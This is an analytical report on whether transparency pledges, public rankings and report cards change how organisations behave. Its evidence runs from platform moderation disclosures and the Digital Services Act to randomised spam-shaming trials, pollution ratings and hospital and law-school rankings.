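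These results are a slightly unfair test of the 2018 pledge. Companies had endorsed the 2018 edition, which didn't include the number of appeals, and they had less than nine months to respond to the second edition. But the first item on the 2018 list was the total number of posts and accounts flagged, and the reports from Meta (Facebook's owner), GitHub, LinkedIn and YouTube didn't give it. Even Reddit published breakdowns by country only for government requests and legal violations. The 2018 text also lists the locations of flaggers and affected users, though the qualifier "where apparent" may excuse Reddit's omission.

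The sample shows no sign that endorsers disclosed more than other companies, though 13 reports are far too few to rule out an effect. Eight of the reports came from companies or platforms that had endorsed the principles, and five came from Amazon, Microsoft, Pinterest, TikTok and Twitch, which hadn't. (GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft but endorsed the principles themselves.) Three of the eight endorsers (38%) published a total for flagged content, as did two of the other five (40%). Pinterest also published the number of appeals and their outcomes, while three endorsers, Twitter, GitHub and LinkedIn, didn't publish even the number.

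### Removal totals without error rates

Cosmetic compliance is easiest when a standard asks for a figure that reveals little on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two platforms each remove a million posts in a quarter, but one removes 20,000 of them by mistake and the other 200,000. Both can report a million removals, with every breakdown the 2018 principles ask for, without making fewer mistakes, and readers can't tell from the reports which platform is more careful.

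Figures on appeals help, but they can also mislead. Suppose the careless platform receives 50,000 appeals and restores 30,000 posts. Its users win 60% of their appeals, and the platform has admitted to mistakes in

30,000 / 1,000,000 = 3% of its removals.

The true error rate is 20%. Appeals understate it because most users whose posts the platform wrongly removed never appealed. Some may not have known their posts were gone. A platform that notifies fewer people would receive fewer appeals and appear more accurate.

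A better method is to have people recheck a random sample of removals. If they examine 1,000 posts and find 200 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 20%, whether or not anyone appealed. In the consultation, the Brazilian research centre InternetLab similarly suggested that companies could give human moderators and automated tools the same posts and publish how the results differ. The Centre for Internet and Society in India asked for the tools' error rates and for the rate at which companies restore wrongly removed posts.

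Urman and Makhortykh found this weakness in real reports. TikTok published the number of successful appeals but not the number that failed, so nobody could calculate a success rate. LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, Twitch and YouTube reported how many posts they removed after automated systems flagged them, but none reported how many users appealed those removals or how many of them won. The researchers warn that the lack of common requirements makes "transparency washing" easier. They couldn't establish whether companies chose flattering figures or didn't collect the others.

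Publishing more numbers doesn't always make a company more transparent. In its submission to the coalition, Meta argued that describing how it hires, tests and trains moderators is more informative than stating that they are all proficient in a language. That is reasonable for language skills, but a description of training doesn't show how often moderators are wrong.

### Holding a company to its word

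The usual reply to the charge of cosmetic compliance is that critics can hold a company to a public pledge. EFF counts only public statements because a company that weakens a published policy has to do so publicly. The coalition used the endorsements this way when it named the 12 platforms and reported that only one had done everything the coalition asked.

Critics can check a specific pledge more easily than a general one, because a company can say that it still supports the spirit of a document whatever it publishes. Apple had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles in general terms, but in 2018 it also publicly promised to report government requests to remove apps, starting with the second half of that year. EFF gave Apple two stars for this promise in 2018 and two more in 2019, when EFF was still quoting the promise instead of a published report. By the time Urman and Makhortykh examined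 Apple's reports, they included figures on these requests and on appeals in such cases. But Apple still published nothing on apps that it removed on its own initiative, which are the first figures the Santa Clara Principles call for.

Companies that start reporting voluntarily may not keep it up. Access Now found that 11 of the 70 companies in its index of transparency reports, about 16%, had missed at least one year after they started.

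### From a pledge to the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the Council of the EU approved in October 2022, requires many of the same practices. The table compares it with the 2018 principles.

| | 2018 principles | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | Posts and accounts flagged, removed and suspended | Government orders, users' notices, removals on the company's own initiative, complaints and reversals (Article 15) |
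| Accuracy of automated tools | Not requested | Indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error (Article 15) |
| Explanation to the user | For removals and suspensions | Also for downranking and lost payments (Article 17) |
| Appeal | Human review by someone new to the case | Free complaint for at least six months, not decided by automated means alone (Article 20) |
| Individual decisions | Told only to the user | Also sent to a public database (Article 24) |
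| If the company doesn't comply | Criticism | Fines |

The Act goes further than the 2018 principles in most rows, and its error-rate requirement fills the gap described above. The principles are stricter about who hears an appeal, since Article 20 doesn't require it to be heard by someone who had no part in the first decision.

The overlap doesn't prove that the Act's drafters used the principles. Germany's Network Enforcement Law, passed in 2017, the year before the coalition published anything, already required platforms to report on how they moderate posts. Urman and Makhortykh compare the Act with the principles but don't trace one to the other. A drafting document that cites the principles, or testimony from an official who worked on the text, would be much better evidence.

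The Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* says that the principles are "not a template for regulation" and that states shouldn't turn them directly into legal mandates. It warns that such mandates could be too expensive for new companies and could give governments a pretext to restrict speech. The EU partly addressed the concern about expense by exempting small companies from the reporting duties.

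Urman and Makhortykh note that companies tended to publish the data required by the German law only for Germany. If a scandal or a company-wide change in policy had prompted these disclosures, the companies would probably have published similar figures for other countries too, so the law is the likely cause. A legal duty may therefore do little for users outside the country that imposes it.

### What platforms disclose under the Act

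*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' transparency reports with all of the statements of reasons they sent to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. There were about 630 million statements, each explaining one moderation decision. Six of the platforms had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, X (then Twitter) and YouTube. Pinterest and TikTok hadn't, but EU law covers them too.

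These platforms' voluntary reports gave totals, but a researcher can now use the database to look up the grounds for an individual decision, the kind of content or account it affected and how the platform reached it. The platforms also have to publish their average number of monthly users in each EU country. Since July 2025 their transparency reports have had to follow a common template, which addresses an old complaint. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), a proposal for similar reports by AI developers, found that readers couldn't easily compare social media companies' reports, which often didn't explain how the companies had calculated their figures. Papaevangelou found that free-text reports under an EU code let platforms fill them with repetitive and irrelevant material.

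The legal duty hasn't made the data reliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country with 18 million residents. That figure was still 1.65 times the number of residents, businesses and tourists combined. Facebook and Instagram sent nothing to the database for two days in July 2025, though they quickly caught up.

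Two sets of disclosures help outsiders find such faults. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but said in their database entries that the decisions weren't fully automated. Nobody outside the companies would have noticed this contradiction if each company had published only one voluntary report.

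The same earlier studies found that platforms often chose vague categories in the database and cited their terms of service without naming the exact rule, though the 2018 principles had asked companies to tell users which rule it was. The database also leaves out the posts, so researchers can see that a platform called something hate speech but can't judge whether it was. They would need the platforms' internal data to do so. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers seek access to that data, but they have met substantial obstacles.

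## Controlled experiments: publishing security rankings of organisations

EFF, Ranking Digital Rights and the Santa Clara coalition had no control groups. From 2011, researchers based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin published security rankings for some organisations, withheld them for others and compared the two groups. They ranked organisations by the amount of spam leaving their networks, a measure of practice rather than disclosure, so an organisation could not improve its rank by rewriting a policy.

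### Spam as a sign of weak security

Spammers send much of their mail through botnets, networks of computers they have hijacked without the owners' knowledge. *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues), a paper on an American trial, puts botnets' share of outgoing spam above 90%. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues), a paper on a later trial in Asia, cites a figure above 50%. An organisation that sends a lot of spam therefore probably has computers that criminals control, and the criminals can also use them to steal data or attack other networks. Andrew Whinston, a UT Austin professor who worked on both trials, called outgoing spam "a proxy for poor organizational security" in the university's *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011).

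Outsiders can also count spam without asking the organisation anything. Blocklists, which help mail providers reject spam, run decoy mailboxes and record the internet address that each message came from. The researchers used two of them, the Composite Blocking List (CBL) and the much smaller Passive Spam Block List (PSBL). They then traced each address to its owner in three steps:

1. They found the block of addresses that it belonged to.
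2. They found the autonomous system that the block belonged to. An autonomous system is a group of addresses under one operator, with its own number.
3. They grouped the autonomous systems run by the same operator and looked up that organisation in a business database.

The first experiment stopped after the second step, so it ranked networks, and a large company could have several networks. The American trial went on to the third step. Many organisations use one public address for several computers, which makes it hard to count the infected computers, but not to identify the organisation they belong to.

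Outgoing spam is a noisy measure of an organisation's security. It can fall because criminals have less to sell that month, or because a botnet has moved to other addresses to avoid detection. More than half of the American organisations that sent any spam had only one or two episodes a year.

### Monthly lists of the ten worst networks

In May 2011 the team launched SpamRankings.net, which each month named the ten networks in each listed country that had sent the most spam. It covered the United States from May, Canada from June, and Belgium and Turkey from July. For comparison, the researchers had paired each listed country with one that had a roughly similar population and spam problem. They collected the same figures for these four countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran, but did not publish them. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden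 and colleagues, 2013) analysed 1,718 networks up to January 2012, 1,177 of them in the listed countries.

This was a quasi-experiment, because the researchers chose which countries to list instead of picking them at random. They wanted countries where the site would get attention, and they had press contacts in North America and Europe.

The paper gives each country's average monthly spam before and after the lists began, and its total for April 2011, the last month before the site opened. The table shows how far spam fell from each starting point. The April percentages are calculated from the published totals.

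| Country | Fall from the study's baseline | Fall from April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.67% | 42.27% |
| Canada | 49.28% | 9.98% |
| Belgium | 56.36% | 56.00% |
| Turkey | 45.43% | 45.44% |
| **Average, listed countries** | **54.93%** | **38.42%** |
| Indonesia | 50.42% | 50.95% |
| Malaysia | 42.09% | 44.98% |
| Netherlands | 71.26% | 66.78% |
| Iran | 19.59% | 35.94% |
| **Average, unlisted countries** | **45.84%** | **49.66%** |

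On the study's own baseline, the difference-in-differences estimate (the change in the listed countries minus the change in the unlisted ones) is

54.93 − 45.84 = 9.09 percentage points.

Spam fell by 55% in the countries listed on SpamRankings.net and by 46% in countries where the team published nothing, so looking only at the listed countries would have overstated the site's effect.

The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, however. For the United States, the baseline was the average of March and April, about 105 million messages. April's total was only 57 million, so March's must have been about 154 million if the paper counted both figures in the same way. American spam had therefore dropped by more than half before anyone could read the rankings. The takedown of Rustock, the largest botnet on record, cut global spam by about a third in 2011 and may be the reason. Measured from April,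 the estimate changes sign:

38.42 − 49.66 = −11.24 percentage points.

This result is weak evidence that the lists worked, because it reverses when one month is left out. The reversal doesn't show that the lists backfired, since spam is too erratic for a single month to be a good baseline.

Tang and colleagues based their main finding on a more detailed model, which compares individual networks and adjusts for their earlier spam, number of addresses and country pair. Networks in the listed countries sent 17,757 fewer messages a month than the model would otherwise predict (standard error 4,076; 95% range roughly 9,800 to 25,700). This reduction is 15.9% of what these networks sent on average before the lists, and is the source of the often repeated claim that the site cut spam by 16%.

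The range is probably too narrow because the team assigned whole countries, and there were only eight. The result was still significant after a statistical correction for the small number. The adjustment for earlier spam uses March and April as its baseline, so it doesn't remove the problem with the American figures. Before the model adjusted for earlier spam and network size, the estimated effect was 103,197 messages, almost six times as large as the adjusted estimate.

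### Which networks responded to the lists

Networks that initially sent more spam cut it more. The lists had room for at most 310 names over the whole period, so most of the 1,177 networks in the listed countries never appeared on one. *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management* (Tang and Whinston, 2020), a later analysis of the experiment, found that unlisted networks in those countries also reduced their spam, but by less than the listed ones. Tang and Whinston attribute the reduction among unlisted networks mainly to greater awareness, and among listed ones mainly to concern for reputation. Large organisations, and those that provide internet access to others, responded most.

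Part of the gap between listed and unlisted networks would have appeared even without the website. A network gets onto a list of the ten worst in an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better. The fairest comparison is therefore between the listed networks and the networks in unlisted countries that would have made the list.

The chief security officer of a medical centre told the researchers how the centre responded to being listed. When it first came top of the list, staff found one user whose account had sent thousands of messages and asked her to change her password, which stopped the spam at once. The next month they found another. The officer wrote that the listing "added additional impetus" to stay clean. In *The Big Medical Drop in SpamRankings.net*, John Quarterman also cited medical organisations as early, tentative confirmation that the rankings had an effect.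 The officer's account of specific steps is more useful evidence, because Quarterman helped to run the site and picked out medical organisations after seeing the results.

### Private and public reports to 7,919 American organisations

The American trial avoided most of these problems by assigning organisations at random. The researchers divided 7,919 organisations into three equal groups after matching similar ones. One group received nothing. The researchers emailed the other two at the end of January and again at the end of March 2014. Each email gave the organisation's spam volume, its rank within its industry, the addresses sending the spam and a link to a web page with more detail. The only difference was that one group's pages were private, while the other group was told that anyone could search for its results on a public website.

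Monthly spam figures were erratic, so the team compared average spam in the six months from February to July 2014 with the six months before January. It also examined February and April separately, because they came directly after the emails. The table converts the results into approximate percentages, with 95% ranges in brackets. "Heaviest senders" are the quarter of organisations that had sent the most spam before the trial, about 48 messages a month or more as counted by the blocklists.

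| Spam compared with the control group | Private report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations, six months | −1% (−13 to +12) | −7% (−19 to +7) |
| Heaviest senders, six months | −8% (−21 to +6) | −26% (−40 to −8) |
| Heaviest senders, two months after emails | −16% (−27 to −4) | −28% (−44 to −8) |

Across all organisations, neither kind of report had a clear effect. Many had sent no spam, so they had nothing to improve. The heaviest senders in the public group sent about a quarter less spam than the control group. (The paper says "only about 30%" as much, but its estimates imply about 75%.) Without adjustments for earlier spam and other characteristics, the estimated effect on these senders is similar in size but too uncertain to rule out no effect. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), a later version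 of the study, used machine-learning methods and again found a significant effect of public reports on large spammers.

The control group mattered here too, because a ranking judged only by how much its worst performers improved would have looked successful even if every organisation had ignored it. Across the whole trial, the organisations that sent the most spam tended to improve after January 2014 and those that sent the least tended to get worse, as one would expect when figures fluctuate. Average spam also fell, perhaps because a run of large data breaches in late 2013, including one at the retailer Target, had made companies more careful.

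In the two months after the emails, the reports worked better in concentrated industries, where a few firms have most of the sales. The pattern wasn't statistically significant over the full six months. It doesn't fit the theory that companies improve for fear of losing customers, because the reports should then have worked best in industries with many competitors. He and colleagues suggest that firms in concentrated industries have more spare profit to spend on security.

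He and colleagues also found that an organisation's spam tended to rise and fall with that of others in the same industry, and more so among organisations that received reports. If organisations copied each other, the measured effect of the reports could have been smaller than the true effect.

### Emails and a public website in Asia

The later trial covered 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. Zhuang and colleagues emailed a randomly chosen half of the firms in July, September and November 2017. The emails reported each firm's spam, the number of phishing websites on its servers (fake sites that trick people into giving up passwords) and how it ranked against its peers. The researchers also published this information on a public site, cybeRatings. Emails reached 565 of the 631 chosen firms, and the researchers compared these with their 565 matched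 firms in the control group. About 41% of the firms that received the emails opened them.

Spam as measured by CBL fell by about 13% relative to the control group. The estimate is −0.135 on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 0.068, so the 95% range runs from almost nothing to about 24%. The other spam source, PSBL, showed no change, and neither did two separate counts of phishing sites. With four outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

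1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19,

if the outcomes are independent. On its own, then, the overall result is modest evidence.

The evidence for an effect is more convincing among firms that had sent spam before the trial. Their CBL volume fell by about 35%, with a range of roughly 15% to 50%, and their PSBL volume probably fell as well. The effect didn't last. The first two emails each reduced CBL spam by about 15%, but after the third the reduction was only 7% and not distinguishable from zero.

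The phishing results suggest that firms fix the problems that affect them. A web hosting company may have little reason to remove phishing sites, because their owners are paying customers and the victims are other people. In the journal version, *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues (2020) found that phishing sites did decline significantly among firms outside the hosting business. Firms in places with more developed information technology also responded more, probably because they had the staff to act.

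### Does publicity add anything to a private warning?

Whinston wants the US government to fund an independent body that monitors companies' security and names the worst offenders, according to McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*. A cheaper alternative would be to warn companies privately. Choosing between the two requires a trial that gives some organisations a private warning and others the same warning plus publicity. The Asian trial doesn't allow this comparison because every firm in its treated group got both the warning and the publicity, and SpamRankings.net had no private version.

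The American trial had both, and over six months only the public reports had a statistically significant effect on the heaviest senders. That isn't yet proof that publicity made the difference, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two are close together. What matters is the gap between them. On the logarithmic scale it is

0.299 − 0.089 = 0.210,

which means that the heaviest senders in the public group sent about 19% less spam than those in the private group. In a trial with three equal groups, the gap between the two treated groups is normally about as uncertain as the gap between either of them and the control group. On that assumption, publicity could have added almost nothing or could have cut spam by a further third.

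In the two months after the emails, the gap was smaller, about 14%, because the private reports were also working. Private warnings may prompt a quick clean-up that publicity then helps sustain, though a trial with only two emails can't establish this.

Few members of the public saw the results. The American website had 2,370 visitors, and about 79% of visits came through direct links, which the researchers took to be the links in their own emails. If publicity had an effect, it was more likely because organisations knew that customers could see the results than because customers saw them.

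A smaller experiment at Delft University of Technology found no clear benefit from publicity. Tuttobene's master's thesis, *Private and Public Information Disclosure to Improve Cybersecurity* (2018), tested whether network operators would install filters against spoofing (sending internet traffic with a false return address). Attackers use spoofing to flood other people's networks, so operators bear the cost of filters that protect others. Tuttobene sorted 99 networks into three groups by country. The first group got no warning and the second got a private email. The third got a private email too, but he also sent its results to security bloggers, emergency response teams and associations of network operators.

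None of the networks in the control group fixed the problem, compared with four of the 30 he warned privately (13%) and six of the 37 in the public group (16%). Both groups did significantly better than the control group, but the difference between them was not significant. The numbers are too small to show whether publicity adds to the effect of a private warning. A simple calculation gives a 95% range of −14 to +20 percentage points for the extra effect, and even that ignores his assignment of whole countries, rather than individual networks, to each group. Someone also posted the website to an operators' group in one of the countries assigned to private warnings, which weakened the comparison.

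Seven operators wrote back to Tuttobene. Most already had filters elsewhere on their networks and hadn't known about the gap, so simply telling them was useful. Operators who visited his website were also more likely to install filters, though they may have already cared more about the problem.

Another trial tested abuse notices, which tell the owner of a network or website that criminals are misusing it. Detailed notices raised clean-up rates, but the sender's reputation made no difference. The trial didn't test publicity, but it suggests that a little-known group can get results by telling the recipient exactly what is wrong.

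The evidence is therefore stronger for warnings than for shaming. The American trial provides some evidence that publicity helps with the worst performers, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. Unlisted networks in the SpamRankings.net countries also cut their spam, but Tang and Whinston attribute this mainly to greater awareness, which private warnings might also have raised.

### From spam to large technology companies

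An automatic count of spam is much harder to game than a star for a published policy, but it measures only one symptom of poor security. The medical centre stopped its spam by changing passwords, which is little evidence of how well it protected patients' records. An organisation could also lower its count by blocking suspicious outgoing mail without fixing the infected computers. None of the three spam experiments measured whether fewer organisations suffered data breaches. The Asian firms learned about their phishing sites in the same emails as their spam but on the whole did nothing about the sites, so a ranking on one problem may not improve security in general.

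The remedy was also unusually easy. The American emails listed the addresses that were sending the spam, so a technician could start with those the same day. Few indicators on EFF's or Ranking Digital Rights' scorecards are as easy to meet. Publishing a policy may be, but EFF's stricter rule on notifying users, for example, required engineering work.

Spam counts are available every day, and SpamRankings.net published new lists every month, so an organisation could see its position change soon after it acted. A company on the Ranking Digital Rights index has recently had to wait three or four years for a new ranking. More frequent grades don't always keep firms responding, though. The Asian firms had largely stopped responding by the third email in five months.

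The organisations in these trials also differ from large technology companies in ways that could make publicity more or less effective. Many were probably hearing about the problem for the first time, whereas Google and Meta have known for years what their critics want. In the American data, spam increased with the size of an organisation's network up to about 60,000 addresses and then declined. He and colleagues attribute the decline to the better defences of the largest organisations. But publicity could also affect large companies more, because a bad grade for Apple makes headlines, while few people would ever have looked up a medium-sized firm on a spam website.

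An effect of the size seen here would be hard to detect in a randomised trial of the large companies. The American trial had about 2,640 organisations in each group and could not detect an effect across all of them, while Ranking Digital Rights has never graded more than 26 companies in one edition.

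## Studies of ratings in other industries

Raters graded factories, hospitals and law schools long before anyone graded technology companies such as Google. Researchers have compared some of these organisations with similar ungraded ones and measured outcomes such as pollution and complications in childbirth. Their studies help explain when organisations respond to grades and how they game them.

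### Pollution at newly rated firms

KLD Research and Analytics, an American company, began rating firms for socially responsible investors around 1990. Its environmental rating lists a firm's "strengths", such as recycling or clean energy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators. In 2001 KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies in a broad American stock index, and in 2003 to the other 2,000. It chose the new firms by size, so firms that already planned to reduce their pollution could not opt in.

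In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this expansion to compare newly rated firms with others. They took their pollution figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants in certain industries must report the toxic chemicals they release. A firm counted as poorly rated if it had at least one concern and no strengths. These firms cut their emissions more than unrated or better-rated firms did.

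Chatterji and Toffel expected the largest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. A firm that released more pollution relative to its sales than others in its industry probably had cheap ways to cut it. A firm in a heavily regulated industry had more to gain because a bad environmental reputation could lead to inspections. These two kinds of firms accounted for most of the extra improvement.

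Poorly rated firms might also have improved without a rating. KLD based its ratings partly on emissions data, so some firms probably got bad grades after a year of unusually high emissions, just as networks appeared on the spam lists after an unusually bad month. The unrated firms were smaller on average, and their pollution may have followed a different trend.

Later results weaken the idea that firms were reacting to a bad grade in particular. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied 252 rated and unrated firms from 2000 to 2004, using the same ratings and federal register. In their first model, relative to unrated firms, emissions fell by 83% at poorly rated firms and by 92% at firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings. The difference between these two groups wasn't statistically significant. Most firms in the better-rated group had a neutral rating,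 so they had little to be ashamed of.

The percentages are too large to take literally. Like many researchers, Sharkey and Bromley analysed the logarithm of emissions, after adding one pound so that they could include firms with none. On this scale a firm that goes from 500 pounds to zero changes by

ln(501) − ln(1) ≈ 6.2,

while one that goes from a million pounds to half a million changes by only 0.7. Small polluters that stopped altogether therefore have a huge influence on the average. The results are better evidence that rated firms reduced their pollution than of how many tonnes they prevented.

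The KLD research also helps distinguish disclosure from practice. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that firms with more KLD concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules. KLD strengths didn't accurately predict either, so an investor who wanted to avoid polluters would have done better to look only at the concerns.

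### When rivals have ratings

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether firms respond to their competitors' ratings. They identified each firm's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings, then calculated what share of them KLD had rated the year before, which averaged 26%. They followed each firm over time, adjusting for its size, the general fall in pollution and its competitors' emissions.

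Each extra percentage point of rated competitors went with a 6.6% fall in a firm's emissions. Again the size is hard to believe, since a ten-point rise would cut pollution in half. The more useful result is which firms responded, and in which industries:

| Firm's own rating | Less regulated | Heavily regulated | Less competitive | More competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Emissions fell | No clear change | Emissions fell |
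| Good, mixed or neutral | Emissions fell | Emissions fell | Emissions fell | Emissions fell |
| None | No clear change | Emissions fell | No clear change | No clear change |

Ratings are supposed to discipline the firms in the top row. These firms cut their pollution as more of their competitors were rated, but only in industries with heavy regulation, such as chemicals and mining, or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that policymakers should use ratings to complement regulation and competition, not replace them.

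In the more competitive industries, however, poorly rated firms with an average share of rated competitors had higher emissions than unrated firms, which doesn't fit this account well. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that some of these firms had decided to concentrate on their market and neglect the environment. The sample of 252 firms, few of which had a poor rating, may also be too small to support such a detailed model.

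The evidence that ratings affect unrated firms is weaker still. Unrated firms responded in only one of the four settings in the table, although Sharkey told Notre Dame Business' *When Does Reputation Matter?* that "peer pressure works". That result had a p-value of 0.02, but if there were no effect in any setting, four independent tests would still have about an 8% chance of producing at least one result that strong. If the effect is real, comparisons with unrated firms are most likely to underestimate the effect of ratings in heavily regulated industries.

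Firms supply the register's figures themselves, so they could have responded by reporting less pollution without producing less. But the law requires them to report, and the US Environmental Protection Agency inspects plants and fines those that misreport. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether the reported reductions were smaller in states with frequent inspections, where lying is riskier, and found no sign that they were. This check is rough, because they had inspection rates only from 2009 and classified each firm by the state of its headquarters, though its plants may be elsewhere.

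### Hospital report cards in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published grades for 24 hospitals around Madison, Wisconsin. The report, QualityCounts, showed whether each hospital had more deaths and complications than expected given how ill its patients were. The Madison newspaper carried the report as an insert, employers sent it to their staff at home, and libraries handed out copies, so it reached the public more directly than most technology scorecards have.

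Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the state's other 98 general hospitals for comparison. They randomly chose which of these would receive a private report on their own performance and which would receive nothing. Nine months after publication they asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, then used state records to see how patients had fared over two years. The clearest results were for obstetrics:

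| Obstetrics | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Hospitals with a worse-than-expected score at the start | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Of these, still worse than expected two years later | 1 | 10 | 7 |

(The counts in the last row follow from the proportions and the test result in the 2005 paper.)

Seven of the eight low-scoring hospitals in the public report (88%) improved, compared with five of the 12 that received no report (42%).

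These are small numbers. If the report made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large between the public and no-report groups would be about 7%, according to an exact test on the counts. For the gap between the public and private groups, the chance is about 3%.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with either kind of report improved more than those with none, but the public and private groups improved by almost the same amount. This result differs from the first mainly because of one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. When Hibbard and colleagues left it out, the public group again did significantly better than the private one. But the hospital belongs in the comparison because large hospitals treat many patients, so a report that fails at the largest one does less good than the number of improved hospitals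 suggests.

A more basic problem is how the 24 hospitals were chosen. Hibbard and colleagues assigned private reports at random, but the public group consisted of the hospitals in the Alliance's area, which were already dealing with organised employers who cared about quality. The three groups had similar scores before the report, but nobody had asked what improvement work was under way, so the Madison hospitals may already have been doing more.

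Concern for their reputation seems to have been enough to make hospitals respond. Managers at low-scoring hospitals in the public report expected damage to their public image but didn't expect to lose patients, and they were right about the patients. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance's employers and found no shift from low-rated to high-rated hospitals in the following year. Patients there couldn't easily switch, because more than 85% of local doctors belonged to arrangements that tied them to one hospital.

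Managers at the lowest-scoring public hospitals were the most sceptical about the report's data, yet their hospitals had the most improvement work under way. The Alliance never published a second edition, so a single report may have had an effect that lasted two years. But the hospitals couldn't know that no more grades were coming.

A review in The Hospitalist looked at nearly a dozen studies of whether public reporting leads hospitals to work on quality, and concluded that it does so fairly consistently. The evidence on patients' health is more mixed. Some studies have found lower death rates after publication, while others found no effect. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities with report cards and found that the effects varied greatly. Report cards had less effect where employers and hospitals were fighting over the method or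 over whether to publish the results at all.

### How surgeons and law schools improved their scores

A hospital can lower its death rate by treating patients better or by treating healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. (The numbers are invented.) The overall death rate is

(0.8 + 2) / 100 = 2.8%.

If the surgeon turns away half of the very sick patients, it becomes

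(0.8 + 1) / 90 = 2.0%.

The surgeon's skill hasn't changed, and ten people have lost an operation they may have needed. Publishers try to prevent this by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from the patients' recorded illnesses. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the records leave out.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients in states without report cards, before and after publication. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding difficult cases. One benefit was that very sick patients who did have surgery were more likely to go to hospitals suited to them. Overall, however,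 spending rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

The researchers could see the harm because they followed heart attack patients in general, including those who never had surgery. Someone who looked only at the published death rates could have concluded that the report cards were a success. But only two states had report cards, so another change in those states could have affected the results. The study also covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have learned to treat sick patients better after that.

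The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks law schools on measures that include students' test scores and graduates' employment. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder interviewed law school staff about how they responded to the rankings. Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed.

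Sharkey and Bromley summarise the same researchers' later interviews, which also covered employers and former students. The schools denounced the ranking at first but gave in because applicants and employers used it. They then adopted changes that raised their position, even when the benefit to students was unclear. The interviews can't show how much each change raised a school's rank, and there was no comparable group of unranked schools. The interviews are still good evidence about motive, since administrators had little reason to invent stories that made their own schools look bad.

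The schools and surgeons in these cases went beyond cosmetic compliance and changed what they did. Technology companies could respond to scores in similar ways. If a scorecard graded companies on the share of government data demands they reject, a company could raise its percentage by starting to count every incomplete email from a police officer as a rejected demand, which would not make any customer safer.

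A good grade can also lead a firm to do less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a later study of KLD's rating for charitable giving. Firms that KLD recognised as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of earnings to about 1.5%, while rated firms that fell short of recognition didn't respond. The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and didn't want the extra attention. Managers may have less of that fear about spending on privacy or security, which customers also value. But a publisher that gives full marks for meeting a fixed standard offers companies no reason to exceed it.

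### Do the same conditions hold in technology?

The polluters had many inexpensive ways to reduce emissions. Sharkey and Bromley mention an electronics firm that reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals firm whose supervisors walked round every four hours looking for leaks. A technology company's least expensive option is often to publish a document, as many did with their police guidelines. The difference lies in what the rater measures. The researchers counted pounds of chemicals, so a step counted only if it reduced pollution, whereas a scorecard that counts policies will mostly lead companies to write policies. Encrypting email between providers is one of the few ways a technology company could earn a mark with a fairly modest change to its systems.

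The number of indicators also affects how organisations respond. When a later Wisconsin programme published measures of doctors' performance, medical groups said they could act on only some of them and had to set priorities, according to the Commonwealth Fund. A company scored on the 58 or so indicators of Ranking Digital Rights also has to choose, and the scoring doesn't make it choose the ones that protect users most.

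Poor ratings had no clear effect on pollution in lightly regulated industries, and American internet companies have been closer to those industries for most of the period since 2011. On this evidence, scorecards should have more effect in the European Union, or shortly before a new law, than in places where companies expect no regulation. The telecom companies' recent gains in governance fit this prediction, since they came as European reporting rules spread. But the prediction is hard to test, because if ratings work best when a law is approaching, researchers will have trouble separating a rating's effect from the law's.

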